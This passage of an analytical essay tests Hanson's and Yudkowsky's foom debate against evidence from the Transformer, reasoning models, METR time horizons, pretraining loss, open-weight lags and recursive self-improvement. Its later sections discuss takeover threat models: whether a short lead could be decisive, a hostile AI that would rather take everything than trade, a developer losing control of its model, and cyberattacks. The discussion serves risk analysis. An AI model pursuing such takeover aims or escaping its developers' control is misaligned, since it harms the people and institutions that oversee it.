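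### What the Transformer was worth

The Transformer appeared in June 2017, four months before AlphaGo Zero. The leading language models of the time used LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time and carry forward a kind of summary of what they have read. A Transformer compares all the words in a passage at once.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much this change contributed relative to other improvements. They measured contributions in compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of 10 means that a new method matches the old one's performance with a tenth of the computation. They trained small Transformers, removed improvements such as better optimisers one at a time, and measured how much extra computation the models then needed. Most of the improvements gave a gain of less than 1.5. All of them together, including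 the switch from LSTMs, gave a gain of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

This was puzzling because an earlier study by Ho and colleagues had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the difference to scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one, and by extrapolation it reached about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017. Chinchilla scaling, the rule that model size and training data should increase in equal proportion, also mattered more in larger runs. The table gives the estimates for the budgets of 2023. Because gains multiply, the shares are calculated from logarithms.

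| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the explained gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes studied | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or a long tail of small improvements may explain the gap. But even if small improvements account for all of it, the Transformer still accounts for 59% of the total. Hanson's first premise therefore looks wrong for algorithms, since a single advance contributed more than all the others combined. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is more punctuated than smooth.

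The estimate is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by 2023 standards. The paper also acknowledges that more tuning might have improved the LSTMs. Even if the measured difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers is 25% too high or too low, the Transformer and the rebalancing still account for most of the explained gain.

The picture is closer to Hanson's when growth in computation is counted alongside better algorithms. According to Ho and colleagues' figures, developers increased the computation used for training by seven orders of magnitude over about a decade, while algorithms contributed a little over four. The Transformer's factor of 352 is about two and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly 22% of the combined total.

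Second, the gain came gradually. Training budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year, for combined growth of nearly 12-fold. At that pace, the Transformer's 77-fold advantage at 2017 budgets was worth less than two years of ordinary progress, while AI Impacts required ten years' worth for even a moderate discontinuity. The rest of the advantage came year by year as budgets grew, so a large innovation produced a fairly smooth curve.

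An innovation of this kind is also hard to recognise early. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it may look modest in a small experiment and prove valuable only after somebody has paid for a large one. This makes it less likely that one team will find the decisive insight, recognise its importance and hide it; Google, for example, published the Transformer.

Large-scale pretraining, in which developers train one network to predict enormous amounts of text before adapting it to particular uses, is harder to count as a lump. The idea that pretraining was worth so much money may have been a large insight, but the spending rose over many years.

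More recent progress seems to owe even more to algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, proposed the 2020 rule for balancing model size and data that Chinchilla scaling corrected. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than most outsiders had estimated. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This evidence is equally consistent with progress coming from a few large ideas or from a great many small ones.

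Outside estimates of the speed vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency grows about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. It includes post-training, and it tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation, often after others had reached it with more. Estimates also depend on the baseline. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of increasingly large modern models becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary Transformers.

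### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem in a long chain of written steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the effect of reasoning models on four measures of ability. On three of them, the best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to non-reasoning models and another to reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that the other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check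 the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its general index to April 2024. That is five months before o1-preview, which counts slightly against the idea that reasoning models explain all of the acceleration. Other practices were changing over the same period, including how much computation developers let a model use while answering.

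*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) better isolates the contribution of training after pretraining by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 for general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that increase came from reinforcement learning. The increase took eleven months, with o1-preview and o1 released in between.

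Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. That is about eleven months of progress at the combined growth rate of nearly 12 times a year. This is a minor discontinuity, and the steeper trend that followed matters more, as it did with the ceramic superconductors that AI Impacts studied.

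The result of Hanson's test therefore depends on which advances one counts. With the invented rates used above, and the eight years from 2017 to 2024, counting only the Transformer leaves the odds unchanged. Counting reasoning models as well shifts the odds by a factor of five towards the person who expects frequent large advances, and adding AlphaGo Zero raises that factor to about 25. I treat the larger figures with some suspicion, because anyone who looks back over a decade for its most famous advances will find several. I would put most weight on the Transformer's share of algorithmic gains, which doesn't depend on counting. Hanson also said in 2019, two years after the Transformer appeared, that this kind of example could change his mind.

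### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in time taken by human experts, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given reliability, usually half the time. METR gives a system many software tasks that people have also done, and fits the curve

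*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, β sets how sharply *p* falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The horizon *h* is the task length at which *p* is one half.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 110 minutes with o3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The horizon's growth has risen from a little over threefold a year to about tenfold.

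No single release stands out from this record as a discontinuity, but the test is very hard to meet when a trend is this steep. At one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by about 145,000, so a model could go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a year without counting as even a moderate jump.

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged the exponential fit in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that growth had already passed its steepest point, on 6 June 2025. Such a curve is at half its final height at that point, so with the best models of mid-2025 at roughly two hours, it implied a ceiling of around four hours. Their more elaborate model separates the ability of the underlying network from the contribution of reasoning. Its forecast diverged from METR's in July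 2026 and levelled off soon afterwards. Ge and colleagues offered this as a plausible alternative and asked others to test it on later data, and the November figures go clearly against it.

Their mathematics is still useful because it shows how a smooth exponential can consist of lumps. Suppose overall ability is the product of *k* technologies, each of which grows along its own S-shaped curve, and the curves level off one after another. Each technology adds about one unit to the product's growth rate until it matures, and then adds nothing. The growth rate therefore starts near *k* and falls by one each time a technology matures, unless somebody invents a new one. A straight line on METR's chart could come from a steady supply of large breakthroughs or from thousands of small improvements.

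The measure has other weaknesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

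A more basic objection is that AI ability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that calling a model a leap or an increment requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no existing measure provides one. If he is right, the record can show when one measure sped up or slowed down relative to another, but not that ability itself grew smoothly.

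Models also perform better on METR's tasks than at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times those that OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months at the current doubling time, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a similar gap in METR's own tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

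### The break in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of prediction loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He regards prediction as the main source of intelligence in modern AI and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability these models assigned to the correct token, e^(−loss), therefore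 rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast, although the usual scaling laws imply a slowdown. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate, so by November OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concludes that Ge and colleagues, among others, were wrong to think that the underlying networks had stopped improving much.

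However, the old trend is a poor guide to normal progress. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08 within about a year, which equals more than three and a half years of progress at the fitted rate. The average of 0.022 a year must therefore combine a rapid fall with a long period of little change. gw (2026) offers an explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this reading, an obstacle delayed many ordinary improvements, which then became public together, and nobody need have made a large discovery.

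That explanation would preserve Hanson's view of where progress comes from, but it weakens the inference that small innovations lead to smooth progress. Rivals compete with finished models, so a company that combines two years of small advances in one model can surprise them as much as a company with one brilliant idea.

Other measures, including capability scores, also show no break to match the loss's abrupt fall in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a sharp improvement in prediction need not produce an equally sharp improvement in what a model can do. Kaplan stresses that the loss also omits reinforcement learning altogether. Reasoning models raised capability scores in 2024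 and 2025 without lowering the loss.

Anthropic's record is even harder to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had to leave out most of its most informative evidence at the company's request. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the public evidence and thought it fitted a substantial jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep as before. With so few data points, it is hard to distinguish a jump from a change of slope.

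### Steady ability and sudden results

Progress in mathematics has been far more abrupt than any of these trends. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark run by Epoch AI, was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

A steady rise in ability could produce that result. In Epoch AI's own model of mathematical ability, a system of ability θ has a chance σ(*a*(θ − *b*)) of solving a problem of difficulty *b*, where *a* is how sharply the problem separates strong systems from weak ones. If θ rises at a constant rate, the odds of success multiply by the same factor every month. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 97.6% means about 41 to 1, so going from one to the other in 14 months requires the odds to double about every six weeks. At that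 pace, a score stays below 10% for a long time, climbs from 10% to 90% in nine months, and then levels off near 100%. The true path may have been less even, but the two scores alone are not evidence of a leap.

Progress on open problems in mathematics was faster still. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked these problems by how often papers mention them. AI and human mathematicians together resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. By AI Impacts' measure, this is a moderate discontinuity of over 33 years, because more than 34 years of earlier progress happened in half a year. At the pace of the best single year before 2026, when mathematicians resolved four, it would have taken about eight years. djbinder also found no sign that AI was mainly resolving problems that need only a counterexample.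 Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Open problems in mathematics are particularly likely to be solved at around the same time, because mathematicians have already solved the ones within their reach. A list of famous unsolved problems therefore leaves out nearly everything below a certain difficulty. A system whose ability rises steadily solves none of the listed problems for years, then many come within its reach at once when it passes the best human mathematicians. The record time for crossing the Atlantic similarly jumped in 1919, when steadily improving aircraft first became able to fly across it.

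Pachocki's figures show how hard it is to predict new abilities from loss, even though loss falls smoothly. The typical probability of the correct token rose by about seven percentage points between GPT-4 and the model that began to transform mathematics, at a loss of 0.76. No one could have told from the loss alone that this value would be important. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability reaches about 50%, but we can't tell from the loss what they will be. This is close to Yudkowsky's old complaint that progress looks gradual only on a graph that people choose afterwards.

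### Whose predictions were better

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn reviewed the 2008 debate and its sequels for predictions that later events had tested. The table gives the review's clearest verdicts. Cyc, in the first row, was a project to give a computer common sense by typing in millions of facts by hand.

| Question | Who came closer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky | Hanson thought so, but modern systems have no need of it. |
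| Would AI arrive before scanned human brains? | Yudkowsky, slightly | Brain scanning remains distant, though both men were very unsure. |
| Could AI systems share what they had learned? | Hanson | Designs converged, and developers reuse parts of one network in another. |
| Would improvements to one system help others? | Hanson | A better Transformer helps with speech, images and text. |
| Would powerful AI need vast computing power? | Hanson | Yudkowsky thought a 2008 desktop could probably run a human-level mind. |

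1a3orn concluded that Hanson did a little better overall, but conceded that other weightings could produce a tie. Some readers objected to the third verdict because merging two language models usually works only if they share a starting point, and companies mostly train new models from scratch.

The review left open whether progress would need a few insights or a great many. Yudkowsky had guessed that AI at the time was about ten insights away from human level, perhaps only one or two. Hanson expected it to take thousands of small ones. Later work by Gundlach and colleagues supports Yudkowsky in that some insights mattered much more than others. It supports Hanson on what the insights required, because the Transformer's advantage is small without enormous computing power. A lone team working in a basement with ordinary computers would have gained very little from inventing it.

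Each man was also partly right about the value of human knowledge. Language models learn from a large fraction of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view. Reasoning models then improve through their own trial and error, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned.

Yudkowsky has said that history matched his side of the debate better than Hanson's, and that events turned out more extreme than his own side had argued. GPT-3 had a simpler design than he had expected and handled a wider range of subjects, whereas Hanson, he says, thought AI would need separate training for many specific domains. He also recalls arguing that humans design cars without having a part of the brain for designing cars, but 1a3orn searched the collected debate for that argument and did not find it. Yudkowsky did say there that human-level AI would work across many domains, but he did not clearly predict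 that simple designs would achieve that breadth.

Yudkowsky made a more specific forecast in 2021, in an exchange with Paul Christiano. He gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano, who expected smoother progress, at first put the chance below 4%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about four, which is useful evidence but not decisive. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said that he and Christiano would both extrapolate straight lines in the near term and would differ mainly about what happens at the end. If so, years of smooth trends are weaker evidence against him than they seem.

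Hanson's worst forecast was about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2012 he asked experienced researchers how far their own part of AI had come towards human level in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, which at a constant pace implies two to four centuries in total. In 2019 he repeated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and said experienced researchers agreed it was not close. He compared the excitement about AlphaGo with earlier booms, when people also took impressive demonstrations as a sign that machines would soon do everything.

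Seven years later, AI systems complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a day, and they have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. They remain weak at some work that calls for judgement, so the forecast has not strictly failed, but it now looks very unlikely. The method assumed a constant pace, while the computation behind the best models was about to grow fourfold every year. Hanson might have noticed this flaw by applying his own view of growth.

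Hanson's most recent full statements on the question appear to date from 2023. He forecast an economic transition within the next few centuries and put the probability of foom at much less than one percent. Both statements came before reasoning models, the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss, and the mathematical results of 2026.

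## How long a leading developer stays ahead

The size of an innovation determines how far ahead its developer gets, and the copying lag, the time rivals need to match it, determines how long the lead lasts. Hanson's third premise is that this lag is short enough for rivals to catch up before a lead becomes a commanding position.

In 2008 Hanson imagined a project that finds twenty deep insights, each of which doubles its system's effectiveness. Together they make the system about a million times as effective, but he thought even that was nowhere near enough for a small project to take over the world. The project would have that large a lead only if it kept every insight to itself. If it finds one every six months and rivals match each one three months later, then after ten years its system is about a million times as effective as at the start, but it has never been more than twice as effective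 as theirs. If rivals need two years to match each insight, its system is sixteen times as effective as theirs.

### How advances spread, and what stops them

Rivals can catch up by five main routes.

| Route | What rivals gain | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The method, often with evidence that it works | Secrecy |
| Staff moves | Know-how, including what failed | Secrecy between teams, employment contracts |
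| Independent discovery | The method, or another that works as well | Too little computing power for experiments |
| Imitation of outputs | Much of the behaviour, without the method | Restricted access, hidden reasoning |
| Released weights | The whole trained model | The developer's refusal, the cost of running it |

Rivals can imitate a leading model's outputs through distillation. They send the model many questions, collect the answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. Staff moves leave fewer public traces, but Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is a striking case. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, revised its index of general ability in late October 2026, the five highest-scoring models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

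A rival could read the Transformer paper and still lack the computing power to benefit much from it. Private data is another barrier. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, suggests that developers who keep their weights private could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users. A rival without those users has nothing equivalent to train on, even if it knows the training method.

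### The argument over sharing in 2008

Hanson looked for a real team that resembled UberTool, his imaginary company whose tools improve one another, and chose Douglas Engelbart's. Engelbart had argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed about a thousand computer professionals the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of almost everyone, but its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation, in his post "Friendly Teams", was that the thousands of small insights behind an effective tool usually come from a large community of builders and users.

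Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because AI systems could not easily use each other's parts. Suppose two systems see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it. Each then stores what it learns about apples in terms the other can't read, even if both run the same program. The barrier is much higher if the programs differ. In 2008, a programmer could buy a database of chess games but not what somebody else's chess program had learned, and found it easier to start from the raw examples. Yudkowsky expected the same barrier for improvements in code. A system could modify itself far more easily than it could sell the modification to a system of another design, so its gains, and the further gains built on them, would stay with that system. He conceded that general insights would spread more easily.

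Hanson argued in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies nearly always begin in a confusing variety of designs and then converge. Inventors once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As standards settle, competitors work on smaller variations, and those who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that pool their improvements. He thought AI researchers neglected compatibility because they cared more about writing papers than making real systems, and that commercial developers would give it more attention.

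A few posts later, Hanson reduced the disagreement to whether AI systems improve mainly through content, meaning their small, modular features, or through architecture, meaning their most important and least modular ones. If systems mainly accumulate content within a common architecture, the whole industry may grow very fast, but it is hard to see how one project could leave the others far behind. If there are many powerful architectural insights to find, one project might get far ahead.

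Hanson drew some encouragement from history. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less unequal outcomes. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily between people than it did between early organisms.

Yudkowsky's second objection was that even if AI systems exchanged every improvement, biological humans could not install any of them, and would be like a country that cannot adopt new technology. Hanson replied that the systems would still need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would endanger those institutions. This dispute over how humans would fare remains even if no single AI system gets ahead.

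### What developers share now

AI designs have converged, as Hanson expected. Ready-made learned content, which Yudkowsky could not find for sale in 2008, is now free to download. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases between February 2023 and August 2026, from Meta's first LLaMA to the Chinese model GLM-5.3. A company can train one of these models further for its own purposes.

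Developers share their training data much less freely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A smaller group of developers, including the research institute Ai2 with its OLMo models, publishes training data and code. The leading closed developers publish neither weights nor full training methods for their best models.

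Yudkowsky's apple problem remains. Nobody can give GPT one of Claude's skills by copying part of one network into the other, because the numbers inside the two networks have no common meaning. But both models produce ordinary text, and that has been enough for one model to learn from another's answers and for models to work together without a shared design. GitHub's Copilot Fusion, for example, divides programming work between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's.

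Reasoning models show how quickly these routes can work. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It did not publish the training method, and it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning, which made imitation harder. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1, with a paper explaining the reinforcement learning behind it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) puts R1 at 130 days behind the closed model whose score it matched, which is exactly the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1.

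Secrecy therefore gave OpenAI a lead of a little over four months over its fastest open-weight rival, after which the method was public. By then OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, in December 2024. Interconnects describes the general pattern as "perpetual catch-up", in which open-weight models take over a task at much lower cost while the best closed models move on to more valuable ones.

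### How large the gaps are

Raschka's method is to take the day on which a model's weights became public and look back to the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Other researchers use similar comparisons, with results that vary a good deal:

- On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.
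- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index from January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.
- In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a finding that Epoch AI published in October 2026, compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and arrived at the lag in the title.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives 4 to 7 months for models tested in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.
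- *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. The lag was 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones.

Public tests probably make trailing models look closer to the leader than they are, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and questions published online can end up in training data. When Artificial Analysis revised its index to base 60% of it on private test sets or withheld answers, the gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out, grew from 3 points to 12. The best model with released weights was 26 points behind.

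Estimates of how long competitors took to match a single release can differ. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind in July 2024, a gap that goes back to the release of GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says the same Llama model only closed the gap to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. By SemiAnalysis's composite score, open-weight models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 appeared in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o.

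All of these figures show how soon an ability becomes available to anyone with the hardware to run it. Whether one developer can dominate depends more on its nearest rival, which is usually another closed developer and much closer behind. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google had drawn level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 53 points. Google's previous model of that class, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30, so Google caught up in a single release.

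The leading developer changed twice in the following weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the revised index on its release on 27 October with 58 points, one more than GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported the next day that Google had taken the lead with 59, although only selected users had access to its model. Twelve days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 and took first place. It still led the closed models on 3 December, when Raschka compared them on a companion index designed to track progress over time.

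These leads depend partly on which tests are used. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were level in September and seven points apart in October, though only the tests had changed. No developer led on every test, either. In October, six models from five developers each had the top score on at least one of the nine tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on one of the two programming tests.

Release dates also leave out part of the true lead because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true lag is the public lag, plus the time the leader kept its model private, minus the time the rival did the same. If the leader waits three months and the rival releases its model at once, a public lag of three months means a true lag of six. The leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so their lead over open-weight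 developers is probably longer than the published figures. The correction is less clear between two closed developers, because both hold models back.

Researchers can also measure a lag only for advances that rivals have already matched. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned in its report that the earlier lag of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

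### What a lag of months amounts to

A steady lag does not mean a steady gap in ability. If the leader's ability doubles every *D* months and a rival follows the same path *L* months later, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

METR's time horizons used to double about every 7 months and now double about every 3.6 months, so a lag of the same length means a larger gap in capability than before.

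| Lag | Leader's advantage, doubling every 7 months | Leader's advantage, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 times | 1.21 times |
| 3 months | 1.35 times | 1.78 times |
| 6 months | 1.81 times | 3.17 times |
| 12 months | 3.28 times | 10.08 times |

When the best models managed tasks of about 110 minutes, a rival three months behind managed tasks of about 82 minutes. With the leader at 27 hours and the faster doubling time, a rival with the same lag manages about 15 hours. To keep the leader's task length at the earlier 1.35 times their own, rivals would have to cut their lag to about a month and a half.

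Mozilla applied this reasoning to METR's data earlier in 2026. It estimated a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a factor of 1.74. Open-weight models were improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months, and at those rates they would have caught up in about eleven months. METR's newer estimate of the doubling time for the best public models is 3.6 months. At that rate, open-weight models would not catch up unless they have sped up too. The estimates cover different periods and models, so they don't by themselves show that the gap is now growing.

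A 1.78-fold lead in task length is also different from a 1.78-fold lead in power or profit. A lead is worth most where the leader can do something valuable that no rival can do. In Mozilla's comparison, both kinds of model could do tasks of less than eight hours, so the cheaper one had the advantage there. For about four months, only the closed models could do tasks of 8 to 12 hours.

### Whether a few months could be decisive

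In the comments on Hanson's "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of technology. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody takes everything, even if competitors share nothing. In the second, one competitor can pull ahead through compound growth, but only if its rivals don't share. The third contains upward cliffs, where one further discovery lets its owner take over the world, however much everybody shared before. He put nanotechnology in the second group and AI in the third.

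Hanson's post argued that people can create an all-out contest over a technology by expecting one. Any large new technology has winners and losers, so any of them can look like a war in which each side must refuse to share and spend everything on winning, and it becomes one if enough powerful groups believe this. He accepted that a lead could sometimes be overwhelming. If one group made the last breakthrough needed to run copies of human brains when computers were already far cheaper than human workers, it could gain enormous wealth and might turn it into military power. But he wanted a very strong argument that AI was more prone to this than every earlier technology.

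Several things favour Yudkowsky here. A machine can do a lot in a few months. He pointed out that a single two-gigahertz processor can perform about 10¹⁵ operations one after another in a week. An AI system with aims of its own would also have little reason to trade if it could take everything, which he illustrated with payoffs of 10 for trading and 1,000 for taking over. The leader can also lengthen its lead by keeping its best model for internal use, as UberTool would. Rivals then can't learn from its publications, imitate the model or use released weights, so they have to rely on departing staff and their own discoveries.

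Computer attacks are the most likely way to use a short lead, because they need no factories and defenders are slow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. This was easier than finding new flaws, because the fixes were already public, but a freely available model months behind the leaders could do it. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. During those same months, however, a closed developer could attack, or lose control of its model, while nobody else had equal tools.

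The atomic bomb is the best historical evidence on Hanson's side. In the comments on *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, one reader proposed it as an UberTool that had worked, and another objected that the United States was not a small team. The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949, and did not lead to lasting control of the world. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had few bombs at first and did not try to conquer its rivals, and because a bomb does not help design the next weapon, while AI does help with AI research. Still, the American monopoly shows that a huge technical advantage, held for much longer than any current lead in AI, can end without one side taking over.

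Another reader thought a hostile AI would resemble a dictator more than a firm, since individuals have seized countries by acting opportunistically. Someone replied that a general who stages a coup needs at least the tacit cooperation of an army. An AI that could run many copies of itself might need the cooperation of fewer people, but it would still depend on power stations, chip factories and data centres that others own and could shut off.

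A lead is decisive only if the developer can use it before rivals catch up. Three months might be enough for a devastating computer attack, but it is very little time to build factories, win customers or defeat an army. None of the leads recorded in late 2026 came close to giving one developer control, and Google's lasted less than two weeks. This supports Hanson's view for developers that sell access to their models and compete for customers, but it is weaker evidence about a developer that stops selling its best model and uses it mainly to build the next one.

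## Whether self-improvement turns a small lead into a large one

A developer that reserves its best model for building the next one gains most if each improvement speeds up later ones. Yudkowsky rests most of his case on this feedback, called recursive self-improvement. With enough of it, a project could pull far ahead without a huge discovery or a long head start. Hanson's fourth premise is that tools have long helped improve other tools, and that this has seldom let a small group outpace everyone else combined.

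### Yudkowsky's recursion argument

In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky separates the things that improve from the process that improves them. Natural selection turned simple animals into cats, but its own procedure of mutation, recombination and reproduction hardly changed. A few of its products, such as sexual recombination, did alter the procedure, and biologists divide the history of life around those events. Similarly, writing and science made later inventions easier, but inventors' brains stayed much as they were when people first farmed. Whoever discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs given evidence, could not rewire their own brain to follow it.

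An AI that can rewrite itself has no fixed part of this kind. If it designs a better method of storing and retrieving memories, it can install the method in itself and use it for all later work, including the search for the next improvement. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If an investor receives $10 of interest every year and spends it, the total received grows linearly, *y* = *mt*, and reaches $30 after three years. Using the interest to buy more bonds produces compound growth instead, d*y*/d*t* = *my*.

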